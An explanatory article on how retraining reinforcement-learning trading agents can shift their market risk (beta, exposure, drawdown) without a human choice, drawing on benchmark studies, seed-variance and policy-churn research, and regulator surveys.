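# Policy drift in learned trading agents: how retraining can change risk-taking without a human decision

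## What a learned trading agent is and how retraining can change the risk it takes

A learned trading agent is a computer program that buys and sells financial assets using a rule that a training procedure has fitted to data, whereas older trading programs follow rules that a programmer wrote by hand. This fitted rule, called a policy, turns what the agent observes, such as prices and its own holdings, into an action, such as the size of a position. Because markets change, firms periodically retrain the agent on newer data, which replaces the old policy. The new policy may hold more or fewer shares in a falling market than the version people tested, even if nobody chose a new level of risk and no limit stopped a trade. Policy drift is a change of this kind, in which retraining causes the agent to act differently in the same market situation.

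A scheduled retraining job, such as one that runs every Sunday night, can change the risk a learned trading agent takes without anyone deciding that it should. In a hand-written algorithm, such a change normally starts when a person edits a line of code or a setting, which leaves a record of the edit that a colleague can question.

### From observation to trade

Wang and Zhang (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading*, trained agents on daily data to trade 20 large American stocks. The agent's observation, or state, is its cash balance, the closing price of each stock, the number of shares it holds of each, and fourteen technical indicators, which are standard summaries of recent price movements such as moving averages. Its action is a whole number for each stock between −k and k, where k is the most shares it may trade at once. Ten means buy ten shares, minus ten means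 sell ten, and zero means make no trade. The market then moves and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. Here the reward is only the change in the portfolio's value.

The method that turns rewards into a policy is reinforcement learning: the program tries actions, registers what follows, and adjusts so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Halperin, Kolm and Ritter (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a guide for investment managers, give the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible:

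$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(S_t, A_t, S_{t+1})\right]$$

In this expression π is the policy, S and A are the state and action at step t, and R is the reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives earlier rewards more weight than later ones, and the expectation is the average over everything that might happen while the agent follows π. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, a formula with very many adjustable parameters. Training adjusts those parameters in small steps, over many passes through past or simulated markets, to raise the expected discounted reward. Some policies always give the same action in the same state. Others give probabilities over actions and draw one at random, so "what the agent does" in a given state means the average over the draws.

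After training, the firm releases the agent by copying the trained parameters into its live system. The agent then trades within whatever limits the firm keeps there, such as a hard block, which automatically stops an oversized order and which a trader cannot override. A careful firm will have tested exactly this set of parameters before release. The tested set is the validated version, and an unchanged copy of it is the natural reference for judging any later policy.

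The formula has no term for risk. It gives the same score to a policy that earns 1 for certain and a policy that earns 11 or loses 9 on a coin toss, because their expected rewards are equal. Halperin and colleagues call this standard form risk-neutral and consider it often inadequate for finance, especially when the reward is plain profit and loss, as it is for Wang and Zhang's agents. The amount of risk such an agent takes is a by-product of the data and of chance in training.

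The usual remedy is a penalty. In one example from Halperin and colleagues, an agent has an hour to sell 100,000 shares, and its reward is the price received, minus one weight times the effect of its selling on the price, minus another weight times the risk of still holding unsold stock. A person sets the weights, so there is a human choice about risk in the system. But the choice fixes a price for risk and leaves the amount open. Take the simplest case, an agent that picks a single position x in the market so as to maximise expected return minus λ times variance. If the data suggest an average return μ and a volatility σ, the best position is

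$$x = \frac{\mu}{2\lambda\sigma^2}$$

With λ = 0.5, μ = 4 per cent and σ = 20 per cent, the position is 1.0. If the next training window is calmer and the estimate of σ falls to 16 per cent, the same λ gives a position of 1.56, so the agent holds more than half as much again although the firm's stated attitude to risk has not changed.

### Why firms retrain, and how

Halperin and colleagues describe financial markets as non-stationary, meaning that their patterns change over time, so a successful strategy has to adapt. A policy fitted to one period becomes outdated in the next, so not retraining an agent also carries risk.

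The simplest form of updating is retraining on a schedule. Wang and Zhang use a version they call forward retraining, in which they divide the test period into slices and, before each slice, retrain the agent on all the data available up to that point. A firm that retrains from scratch discards the old parameters and starts again from random ones. The new policy can differ from the old one even when the data has barely changed, because it also depends on random choices made during training. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and a different seed gives a different policy from the same data. In Wang and Zhang's experiment, the training history from 2000 to 2018 covers almost 4,800 trading days, so another quarter would add little more than one per cent to it. They acknowledge that this kind of learning is sensitive to the seed, but they did not measure how much their results vary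 with it.

Fine-tuning continues training from the current parameters on recent data. The new policy tends to stay closer to the old one, but fine-tuning gives recent months more weight, so training on a quiet year can overwrite some of what the agent learned from a crash.

Continual learning goes further and updates the agent in small steps as conditions change. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to market making, which means quoting prices at which one will both buy and sell. The approach leaves the deeper layers of the network free to learn new conditions and keeps key parameters, which it identifies with a statistical measure called the Fisher information matrix, close to their earlier values. This guards against forgetting but protects less well against a change in risk, because an agent whose parameters have barely changed can still take different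 positions. When two actions score almost equally, a tiny adjustment can switch the agent from one to the other.

All these methods are weak in rare situations. Wang and Zhang list sparse data among the field's open problems, because an agent that learns only from history may miss patterns that seldom occurred in it. Crashes are rare, so the data constrain the policy least in the markets where its positions matter most, and retraining can change the policy most there.

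### Exposure, beta and drawdown

Risk exposure is how much a portfolio stands to gain or lose when the market moves. A fund of 100,000 dollars with 80,000 in shares that move with the market and the rest in cash has an exposure of 0.8, so it loses about 8,000 dollars if the market falls 10 per cent.

Beta estimates the same thing from the portfolio's returns. It is the average percentage change in the portfolio's value when the market index moves by 1 per cent, so a portfolio with a beta of 1.2 loses 1.2 per cent on average when the index falls by 1 per cent. Analysts compute it by plotting the portfolio's returns against the index's and taking the slope of the fitted line. After retraining, beta rose for some of Wang and Zhang's agents and fell for others.

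Maximum drawdown is the largest fall in portfolio value from a peak to a later low. A portfolio that goes from 100 to 120 and then to 90 has a maximum drawdown of 25 per cent, although it ends only 10 per cent below its starting value.

Beta and drawdown depend on market conditions as well as on the agent's policy. A cautious agent that trades through a crash can have a deeper drawdown than a reckless one in a quiet year. An agent that cuts its positions in turbulent markets will show a different beta when markets become turbulent, even if its policy has not changed.

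### Separating policy drift from data drift

Data drift is a change in the market situations the agent meets, with the policy unchanged. To separate it from policy drift, let x(s) be the exposure that the old policy takes in market situation s, and x′(s) the exposure that the new policy takes there. Let d be the old mix of situations, that is, the share of days the market spends in each, and d′ the new mix. Average exposure goes from E_d[x] to E_d′[x′]. Adding and subtracting E_d′[x], the average that the old policy would have produced in the new conditions, splits the change in two:

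$$\mathbb{E}_{d'}[x'] - \mathbb{E}_{d}[x] \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{d'}[x' - x]}_{\text{policy drift}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{d'}[x] - \mathbb{E}_{d}[x]}_{\text{data drift}}$$

Suppose markets are always either calm or volatile. Both the old and new policies hold 1.0 in calm markets, but in volatile ones the old policy cuts back to 0.4 and the new one only to 0.8. Meanwhile, the share of calm days falls from 80 per cent to 60.

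| | Exposure in calm markets | Exposure in volatile markets | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, old mix (80/20) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| Old policy, new mix (60/40) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| New policy, new mix (60/40) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.92 |

Average exposure rose from 0.88 to 0.92, a change few people would question if a risk report gave only the average. The more volatile market alone would have lowered the average by 0.12, but the new policy added 0.16. Exposure in volatile markets has doubled. A limit of 1.0 had no effect because neither policy exceeds it.

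How much the doubling matters depends on how far prices move. If the index typically moves 1 per cent on a calm day and 3 per cent on a volatile one, the portfolio's typical gain or loss on a volatile day rises from 1.2 to 2.4 per cent. Beta reflects this change better than average exposure does, because the fitted line gives most weight to days with large moves. On these figures beta rises from about 0.58 to 0.83, but only after enough volatile days have passed. If the firm releases the new policy during a long calm period, the two policies behave identically, the policy-drift term is zero, and every measure taken from live results looks normal until volatility returns. Listing the difference x′ − x for each situation shows the problem on the day of release.

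The split also depends on which mix of days we choose for weighting the difference between the policies. Using the old mix would give a policy drift of 0.08 and a data drift of −0.04, with the same total of 0.04. The choice matters here because the policies differ only in volatile markets, and volatile days have become twice as common. The formula uses the new mix, so its policy drift compares what happened with what would have happened over the same days if the firm had kept the old policy.

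The agent's own holdings create a harder complication. The example treats a situation as a fact about the market, but the state of Wang and Zhang's agents includes the shares they already own, which depend on what the policy did earlier. Suppose two policies follow the same rule in volatile markets, selling ten shares a day. The old policy enters a volatile period with 50 shares, while the new one bought more during the calm and enters with 100. Three days later they hold 20 and 70. A state-by-state comparison of the two policies in volatile markets will show no difference, and the formula will attribute the extra exposure to data drift, although the new policy caused it. A cleaner comparison defines situations by market conditions only and runs both policies over the same period of prices from the same starting portfolio. Even that is an approximation for a large trader because, as Halperin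 and colleagues point out, large trades themselves move prices.

### What a veto needs

A veto point is a moment when a named person sees a proposed change and can refuse it before it takes effect. To use the veto to control risk, that person must also know how the change would affect risk. Scheduled retraining may lack both the veto point and this information. The server produces new parameters, and if the system loads them automatically, nobody sees them. If someone has to sign off, the parameters are unreadable, and the summary that comes with them may be a profit figure from a test on past data. In the worked example, an approver who learns only that average exposure will rise from 0.88 to 0.92 doesn't know that exposure in volatile markets will double.

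With continual updating, there may not even be a proposal to review, because each step is too small to submit to anyone. The EU's markets supervisor, ESMA (2026), has issued a non-binding briefing on algorithmic trading. According to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, it expects firms to manage the risk that small changes add up to a material change that is never tested. Ordinary change control, in which software teams review edits to code, is of little help because the actions of self-learning algorithms may drift over time even when the underlying code stays the same, as the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, notes in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026). The AFM wants firms to keep records of model versions, retraining history, changes to the objective, and interventions. These records let an investigator reconstruct a change afterwards but don't give anyone the chance to stop it.

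Approving a retraining schedule is a human decision, and that seems enough to hold the firm responsible for the results. The AFM takes the position that firms remain fully accountable for how their self-learning models behave. But the approval does little to explain how the risk came to change, because approving a procedure amounts to choosing its results only if the approver had some idea of the range of results it could give. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) raises a related concern about banks and insurers, that opaque and autonomous models deployed without proper testing and controls could leave a firm taking financial risks that nobody there fully understands at the time.

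### How far trading firms use self-updating agents

Public evidence suggests that trading firms widely use machine learning to forecast prices but make little use of agents that learn which trades to make. In 2023 the AFM found several Dutch trading firms using machine learning on a large scale, almost always to predict prices, and came across no reinforcement learning that chose the actions. Bagattini (2024), an economist at ESMA, described self-updating methods as still rare in practice. The Bank of England reported in April 2025 that algorithmic traders widely used established techniques such as decision trees to calibrate their algorithms, but that autonomous trading models did not yet appear to be widely used in production.

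In March 2025 IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, reported that 63 per cent of 30 regulators and self-regulatory organisations named algorithmic trading as a current or near-term use of AI in their markets. In its parallel survey of 184 industry respondents, under 8 per cent named algorithmic trading, high-frequency trading or market making as a use of their own. The two figures are compatible, since a regulator can name a use if it has seen or expects a single case, and many of the industry respondents may not trade at all. IOSCO calls the results indicative.

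The European figures for 2026 are low. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) counts 836 uses of AI across 728 survey responses, including ten in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. It classes 5 per cent of all uses as highly autonomous. The sample leans towards small firms, though, and only eight responses came from the Netherlands, where several of Europe's largest proprietary trading firms have their headquarters. The AMF's *The Use of AI by Financial Market Participants in France* (2026) covers more than 1,000 reported uses, but respondents gave details of only 106, of which 1 per cent applied directly to providing investment services. The AFM said in April 2026 that firms may use self-learning algorithms to generate signals and improve execution, but that AI agents trading entirely on their own are still uncommon and usually work within human-designed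 approvals and governance.

The newest official source in Britain is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026), the survey found that the use of AI in autonomous trading and execution remains limited. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article relaying the Financial Times, adds that of the roughly 100 firms that responded, 80 per cent have deployed AI agents, 2 per cent give them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than a tenth expect agents to execute trades within a year. It also names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the institutions that do not let AI decide trades on its own.

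These numbers measure autonomy, and policy drift does not require much of it. The "AI agents" that ESMA counts are language models with access to outside tools, not trading policies fitted to prices. A firm that uses learning only for its forecasts is still exposed to policy drift. Wang and Zhang compare their agents with a strategy in which a network predicts tomorrow's price and a hand-written rule holds the stock if the prediction is at or above today's price, and cash otherwise. Retraining the network can change the positions even though the rule stays the same, and a survey of autonomous agents would not count this strategy.

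The public record lacks information on how trading models are updated. ESMA has published counts of AI uses by purpose, technology and autonomy, but no count of models that update themselves. Trading firms treat their models as trade secrets and generally do not publish how often they retrain live models, what method they use, or how retraining affects the models' exposure.

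## Five stock-trading agents retrained on newer data

Wang and Zhang ran all five methods in their benchmark with and without retraining and published a beta for each case. Beta was higher with retraining for two methods and lower for three, by between 0.07 and 0.22. It is less clear whether the newer data caused these differences.

### What changed and what stayed the same

The agents, whose only reward was profit, were trained on data from 2000 to 2018 and traded the 20 stocks through 2019 and 2020. The five methods differ in how they turn rewards into a policy. A2C trains a second network to estimate how good the agent's situation is, and reinforces actions that turn out better than the estimate. PPO limits how far one update can move the policy. DDPG learns a value for each action and moves the policy towards the actions with the highest values. TD3 is a steadier version of DDPG that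 learns two values for each action and uses the lower one, so a single overestimate has less effect. SAC adds a bonus for varied actions, which keeps the agent trying alternatives.

In the table, "once" means an agent trained only on data from 2000–2018, and "retrained" means one updated before each slice of the test period (forward retraining).

| Method | Annual return, once | Annual return, retrained | Maximum drawdown, once | Maximum drawdown, retrained | Beta, once | Beta, retrained |
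|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 20.47% | 29.83% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| PPO | 27.89% | 32.16% | 25.3% | 22.8% | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| DDPG | 55.51% | 29.82% | 33.5% | 33.5% | 1.24 | 1.02 |
| TD3 | 42.00% | 41.89% | 25.2% | 28.7% | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| SAC | 38.95% | 40.44% | 24.2% | 23.2% | 0.90 | 0.83 |

With retraining, TD3's annual return differs by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but its beta is 0.22 higher. If the index fell 10 per cent, the retrained agent would lose 11.1 per cent on average, compared with 8.9 per cent for the other. Its maximum drawdown is also deeper, at 28.7 per cent against 25.2. Someone who watched only returns would miss this added risk. Wang and Zhang judge retraining mainly by annual return, and they describe TD3's performance as "nearly identical with and without forward retraining". The Sharpe ratio, which is return per unit of volatility, is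 slightly lower with retraining, at 1.27 against 1.37.

The return stayed level because the retrained agent earned less from its choice of stocks and more from the market's general rise. Alpha, the part of the return that market moves do not account for, fell from 0.18 for the once-trained agent to 0.13 for the retrained one, or five percentage points a year. The retrained agent's beta was 0.22 higher, which added roughly five points because the S&P 500 rose by about 22 per cent a year over the test period. In a falling market, the extra beta would have made the result worse.

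In the same benchmark's price-forecasting strategy, a person controls the risk by setting λ, the size of the position that a hand-written rule buys. With a larger λ, beta rose from 0.31 to 0.61 and maximum drawdown from 9.6 to 19.1 per cent, while the Sharpe ratio stayed at 1.19. Risk roughly doubled because λ was raised, whereas TD3 has no such setting and nobody chose either of its betas.

### Why a reward of profit alone leaves beta free

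A portfolio's return over some period can be split into three parts:

$$r = \alpha + \beta m + \varepsilon$$

Here m is the market's return and ε is noise that averages to zero, so the expected return is α + βE[m]. A reward equal to profit scores a policy by roughly this sum. If E[m] is 22 per cent, a portfolio with an alpha of 18 per cent and a beta of 0.89 has an expected return of 37.6 per cent, and one with an alpha of 13 per cent and a beta of 1.11 has an expected return of 37.4 per cent. The two earn almost the same reward even though the second swings more, because the reward does not account for the size of the swings.

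The reward was even less sensitive to beta in the training years. The S&P 500 gained only about 3 per cent a year from the end of 1999 to the end of 2018, before dividends, so a difference of 0.22 in beta changed expected profit by well under one percentage point a year, which random daily price movements can easily obscure. The 20 stocks did much better than the index, so the reward favoured staying invested. But some of those stocks swing more than the index and others less, so a fully invested agent's beta can still fall anywhere in a wide range.

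An agent that trades a single rising asset has little of this freedom. In *PPO-HRAP*, Duong and Huynh (2026) trained agents to divide money between cash and a fund that tracks the S&P 500. They warn that an agent rewarded only for profit on such an asset can end up staying fully invested, because more exposure means more profit.

Penalising risk in the reward can limit how much retraining changes an agent's risk-taking, but it doesn't prevent the change. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* tested a reward that gave 90 per cent of the weight to portfolio value and 10 per cent to keeping inventory small. Inventory is the stock a market maker is left holding, which exposes it to price moves. An agent left unchanged through a series of simulated markets reached an average value of 1.14, in the thesis's units, with an inventory of 323. A version that kept retraining on an equal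 mix of old and new experience reached 1.15, with an inventory of 723. Exposure more than doubled while value barely changed, a stronger form of the pattern seen with TD3. These are averages over five seeds, with a spread of 6 around the first inventory figure and 80 around the second, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 400. The combined reward fell from 3,240 to 2,884, so a person tracking it would have had a warning.

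### Limits of the benchmark

Wang and Zhang did not repeat their TD3 runs with other seeds, so the TD3 figures have no such spread. The two TD3 agents were trained separately, and in the first slice of the test period both had learned from exactly the same years. Any difference between them in that slice comes from chance or from their settings. By the crash of early 2020, the retrained agent's price history was at most about 6 per cent longer. Days with large market moves affect a beta most, so the gap of 0.22 probably reflects mainly how two policies with nearly the same training data behaved in one crash.

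The settings differed too. Wang and Zhang had tuned the once-trained DDPG agent individually, but they struggled to find a configuration that suited every retraining window. They suggest this as a reason DDPG's return was so much lower with retraining. It could equally explain its lower beta.

The test covers only two years, when the market rose strongly apart from one crash. The stock list has survivorship bias because it includes only companies that are large today and have traded since 2000, leaving out those that shrank or failed. This inflates the returns and probably makes the drawdowns look milder. Three of the agents also share a maximum drawdown of 33.52 per cent, although their betas range from 1.02 to 1.24. Wang and Zhang do not explain the match, which is a reason to rely less on the drawdown figures. The text is dated June 2021 but appeared on the preprint server arXiv only in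 September 2026, so it is not evidence about recent systems.

Each beta is an average over the test period, not a before-and-after measurement of one live agent. The retrained TD3 agent was a succession of policies, and its average beta of 1.11 could come from one policy at 0.9 followed by another at 1.3.

### Equally good policies that trade differently

There is a general reason to think that chance in training could produce a gap of 0.22 by itself. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary details such as the random seed then determine which one it returns. The researchers found that such models in image recognition, medical imaging, language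 processing and health-record analysis could behave very differently on tests of something the usual score did not measure.

Underspecification differs from the more familiar failure in which the training data don't match the task. That mismatch should produce the same defect in every copy of the model, whereas underspecified copies disagree with one another, so detecting the problem requires training several and comparing them. When an agent is rewarded only for profit, its score does not measure beta, among other things.

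D'Amour and colleagues studied models that make predictions. Agents that act can differ more, because their early choices lead them into different situations. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, note that when an objective has several optimal policies, these usually visit different states or take different actions. In their experiments, they trained networks from different seeds to imitate one expert and selected those that acted identically throughout a model environment. These networks still relied on different inputs, and when the environment changed, a combination of them could be more robust than one alone. Two policies can therefore act identically in every market a trading firm has tested and still act differently in a new one.

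The most direct evidence from trading is a plot in *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) of three PPO policies trained on the euro-dollar exchange rate with the same data and settings but different seeds. Every five minutes, each policy bet on a rise, bet on a fall, or stayed out. The three chose clearly different positions at the same times on the same days. The paper does not quantify the difference, but replacing one of these policies with another would meet the definition of policy drift, even with no new data.

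Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026), in *Beyond Model Capacity*, trained 100 PPO agents with identical settings on 103 Taiwanese stocks, with each agent holding 15 stocks at a time. On an average day, two randomly chosen agents had 2.90 of their 15 stocks in common, compared with 2.18 expected by chance. Five reruns with the same seed, on the same type of device, still produced returns from 83 points below the benchmark to 307 points above it, about 70 per cent of the range across all 100 agents. The seed does not fix the order in which a graphics processor carries out its sums, so tiny rounding differences arise and can grow over a long training run. A firm that records the seed but does not save the trained parameters may be unable to recreate its own agent.

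The agents had learned little, since they did about as well as random portfolios that traded equally often. A stronger training signal might have made their policies more similar. Returns also exaggerate how much policies differ. When Lin and colleagues trained agents to imitate a simple rule, pairs that began from the same parameters shared 13.67 of 15 holdings on average, yet their returns differed by as much as 311 points. Maximum drawdown across the 32 imitation runs ranged from 27 to 39 per cent. The 3.4-point difference between the two TD3 agents looks small next to that range, although the imitation runs covered a different market and period.

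Other trading studies differ in how much their results vary with the random seed. In *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026), the Sharpe ratio of a PPO-based comparison system was +1.33 with one seed and −3.06 with another. In *F²Agent* (2026), the main system's maximum drawdown was 9.79 per cent and varied by only 0.003 across three seeds, perhaps because every version held the same position through the worst fall. Duong and Huynh limit the variation by design. Their agent's final position is 60 per cent a hand-written rule and 40 per cent the trained policy, so replacing one trained policy with another can change the position by at most 0.8, instead of 2. Across five seeds, the agent's total return over three test years was 27 per cent, plus or minus about one percentage point. Because seed variation differs so much between systems, a firm has to measure it in its own.

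Swapping one random seed for another does not, on average, reduce churn, meaning predictions that change when one model replaces another. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) proves that if a randomised training procedure produced the current model, replacing it with another model from the same procedure leaves the expected churn against any fixed alternative unchanged.

### Agents that stopped trading

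Retraining can also remove nearly all of an agent's risk. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained agents on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies, AAVE, ETC and SUI, with exposure set to zero, a half or one. The reward for the agent they call rational was its return divided by recent volatility, minus trading costs and further penalties for volatility and turnover. When trained with a method called REINFORCE, this agent ended up at zero exposure on AAVE and SUI and never traded. It stayed active on ETC with the same reward weights, and an agent with the same reward stayed active on AAVE when trained with a different method, DQN.

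The reward explains why an agent can get stuck holding nothing. An agent with no holdings receives a reward of exactly zero at every step. Buying incurs a fee and a volatility penalty, so if the penalty is strong, early attempts score below zero on average and training makes buying less likely. REINFORCE learns only from actions its current policy takes, so once buying is rare, the agent collects hardly any evidence that could reverse the trend. DQN makes some trades at random and reuses stored experience, which may be why it escaped this outcome on AAVE.

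Aldridge and colleagues treat the collapse as a degenerate solution and say it shows the need to train with several seeds. They mention five seeds per configuration in the methods section, but describe only one run each in the results and limitations. With one run, nobody can tell whether another seed would have traded AAVE.

The same trap appeared in early experiments for *A Three-Phase Foundation Model for Tax-Aware Personalized Portfolio Management* (2026), where the policy repeatedly drifted into holding cash because doing nothing never incurs a trading cost. The remedy was to make cash an explicit choice that competes with the stocks. Duong and Huynh describe a similar instability, in which mild risk penalties leave an agent close to fully invested and strong ones may push it close to zero exposure or into betting that prices will fall. A person sets the weight of the penalty, but the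 resulting exposure can be far from what they intended.

An upper limit on positions has no effect here, since the agent moves away from it. A total collapse in exposure is easy to see on a chart, but if retraining halved an agent's usual exposure, people could mistake the change for prudence. If a desk relied on that agent to hedge other positions, the smaller exposure would leave the firm with more risk.

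### An experiment to separate new data from chance

To find out what retraining itself does, a researcher would take two sets of training data, one that ends earlier and one that includes the newer period, and train many agents on each with different seeds. Every other setting would stay fixed. All the agents would then trade the same stretch of prices from the same starting portfolio. If b is the beta of run s on data set w, then

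$$b_{w,s} = \mu + \delta_w + u_{w,s}$$

where μ is the overall average, δ is the effect of the data and u is the effect of chance, with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two group averages estimates the effect of the new data. With n runs per group, its standard error is σ√(2/n).

The interpretation of the TD3 result depends on the standard deviation, σ, which nobody has published, and Wang and Zhang have only n = 1. If σ were 0.1, the standard error of the gap would be 0.14, and chance alone would produce a gap of 0.22 or more about one time in eight. Across five independent methods, at least one gap that large would appear by chance in almost half of all such benchmarks. If σ were 0.03, the same gap would be five standard errors wide, and chance would be a poor explanation.

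Twenty runs per group would bring the standard error down to about 0.03 in the first case. Five runs per group would be a small sample. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a study of Atari games in which comparisons based on five runs per game wrongly found an improvement more than half the time. The analysis also has to count each training run as one observation. *M3FT* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency trading, does this correctly. It tests each of four seeds on six episodes, averages the six, and counts the four averages as its results, not the 24 episodes.

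The group trained on the old data also serves as a control, because it shows how much retraining changes the agents when the data stays the same. Lin and colleagues saw the need for such a control when they searched for better settings with five runs for each candidate. The winning settings beat the original ones by 13.4 points in validation, but a second batch of runs with the original settings also scored 8.2 points higher than the first.

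*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) has the closest existing design. It trained portfolio agents with five seeds on each of ten overlapping five-year windows. But it tested each group on the year after its window, so differences between groups could come from the agents or the market. It also reports Sharpe ratios, which can stay the same while exposure changes. The crossed experiment needs to test all agents on the same days. It should record beta as well as positions in calm and volatile markets, because similar holdings can produce very different returns. A firm that fine-tunes would start every run from its current parameters, and would also want to know how much a single update changes the agent. One pair of data sets shows only the effect of that particular new data, so the whole comparison would have to be repeated at several dates.

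The spread between seeds matters to a firm even if new data turn out to have no effect, because the firm deploys one policy, not the average of twenty. Two independent runs typically differ by √2 times σ. With σ at 0.1, a firm that retrains from scratch every Sunday would see beta move by about 0.14 from one week to the next, even with no new information. It could shrink these jumps by training several agents and holding the average of their positions. That portfolio's beta is the average of the individual betas, so using nine agents would cut the spread to a third but require nine times as much training.

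## How much one training update changes an agent's choices

Fine-tuning and continual learning adjust an agent's parameters in small steps, but its choices can change abruptly. In agents that play video games, a single update, one of millions in a training run, can change the preferred action in nearly a tenth of the situations the agent meets.

### Measuring policy churn

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, studied two agents that learn Atari games, DoubleDQN and R2D2. In both, a neural network estimates how much reward will follow each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random move. An update adjusts the network's parameters to fit a small batch of stored experience, which for DoubleDQN is 32 moves. The researchers compared the policy π before an update with the policy π′ after it, and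 measured the change in a state s as

$$W(\pi,\pi'\mid s)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi'(a\mid s)\right|$$

W is the share of probability that an update moves from some actions to others. If an agent buys with probability 0.7 and holds with probability 0.3 before an update, and does each with probability 0.5 afterward, W is 0.2. For an agent that always takes its top-rated action, W is 1 in states where the update changes that action and 0 in other states. Averaging W over states drawn from the agent's stored experience gives one figure per update. If the agent always takes its top-rated action, this figure is the fraction of those states where the action changed.

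Across 15 games, this average was about 9 per cent per update for DoubleDQN and 6 per cent for R2D2. The agents differ in network size, optimiser, batch size (R2D2's is 80 times as large) and much else, so churn probably doesn't depend on any one of these details. An agent that makes ten million updates, with churn of roughly 10 per cent per update, changes its preferred action about a million times in an average state.

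Churn is highest early in training, when the agent has most to learn. It was still about 5 per cent per update late in training, when scores had stopped changing, so this late churn was not improving performance. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of the inventors of DQN, how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10 per cent of states. The median guess was 1,000 updates, but the measured answer is about one.

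The changes from successive updates do not simply add up. For R2D2, the share of states where the agent's choice differed from an earlier policy's rose quickly and then levelled off, generally at 20 to 60 per cent, and it was not much larger after 100 updates than after 20. This is consistent with the agent's choices switching back and forth in some states and staying the same in the rest.

### What causes it

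Among other explanations for churn, Schaul and colleagues tested whether agents were switching between actions that do the same thing, which would be harmless. Many Atari games have several such joystick actions. Churn was similar in games with few redundant actions and games with many. When the researchers gave R2D2 three copies of every action, its switches did not concentrate on the copies.

Small gaps between action values contribute to churn. Advantage Learning, a training method that widens these gaps by lowering the values of inferior actions, reduced churn substantially.

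Shifting data was not the main cause of churn. An agent's policy determines what it experiences, so a change in the policy changes the data, which could change the policy again. To break this loop, the researchers trained DoubleDQN normally for 50 million frames, then froze the policy that generated the data while a copy kept learning. Churn stayed high, including when the copy learned from the actual rewards that followed each move instead of from targets based on the network's own estimates.

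Only depth had a large effect in this series of tests. Churn fell dramatically when the researchers froze every layer except the last, so that learning was reduced to fitting a linear formula. They attribute churn to the combination of noisy updates and a deep network, in which each update can affect every state and action, and they think neither is enough alone.

Results from Catch, a toy game small enough for researchers to compute the best action in every state, help explain how an agent can keep changing its choices and still play well. Late in training, the changes were concentrated in states where several actions were equally good, such as when the ball was still high and the paddle had time to spare, and they became rarer in critical states.

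### The chain effect and attempts to reduce it

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, extended the analysis to agents that have one network for estimating values and another for choosing actions. An update that uses one batch of states also changes the networks' outputs in other states. For a small update on action a in state s, the change in the estimated value Q of action ā in another state s̄ is approximately

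$$\Delta Q(\bar s,\bar a)\;\approx\;\eta\;\nabla_\theta Q(\bar s,\bar a)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)\;\delta(s,a)$$

Here η is the step size and δ is the error that the update corrects. The product of the two gradients measures how much the two estimates depend on the same parameters θ. If the product is zero, an update at s does not change the estimate for s̄. In a deep network the product is usually not zero, so a correction based on a calm trading day can change the estimated values of positions in a crash.

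Churn in one network then causes churn in the other. A shifted value estimate changes the direction of the policy network's update, the new policy alters the targets that the value network learns from, and the bias carries over into the next update. Tang and Berseth call this the chain effect. They derive how each step affects the next but do not establish how far the errors grow over a long run.

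Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch of states at each update and penalises changes in the network's output on them since the previous update. It reduced churn and usually raised scores. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, a PPO agent with a network four times the usual width averaged 4,917 with CHAIN and 3,014 without over six seeds. The researchers also tried CHAIN on maze tasks where the agent learns only from a fixed set of past data, much as a trading agent learns from history. Penalising policy churn raised the score in five of six tasks and lowered it in the sixth, although some gains were small compared with the variation between runs. Because the second batch comes from the same stored experience as the first, the penalty rarely covers situations that are rare in the data.

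Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* that churn increases as an agent learns a series of changing tasks and gradually loses its ability to adapt. They trained PPO agents through five successive levels of each of 16 games. Summed over the games, an ordinary agent scored 55.0, an agent that started afresh at each level scored 70.8, and one with a continual version of CHAIN scored 101.8. If each new market regime is like a new level, a trading agent that has been learning for years may churn more than one that started recently. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* addresses the loss of adaptability by mixing a fixed pathway with a learned one in the network.

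A value error can also make an agent avoid something useful. In a grid-world experiment in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026), churn in the value network led PPO to avoid a room on the best route. A variant that evaluated each policy for longer before replacing it found the route.

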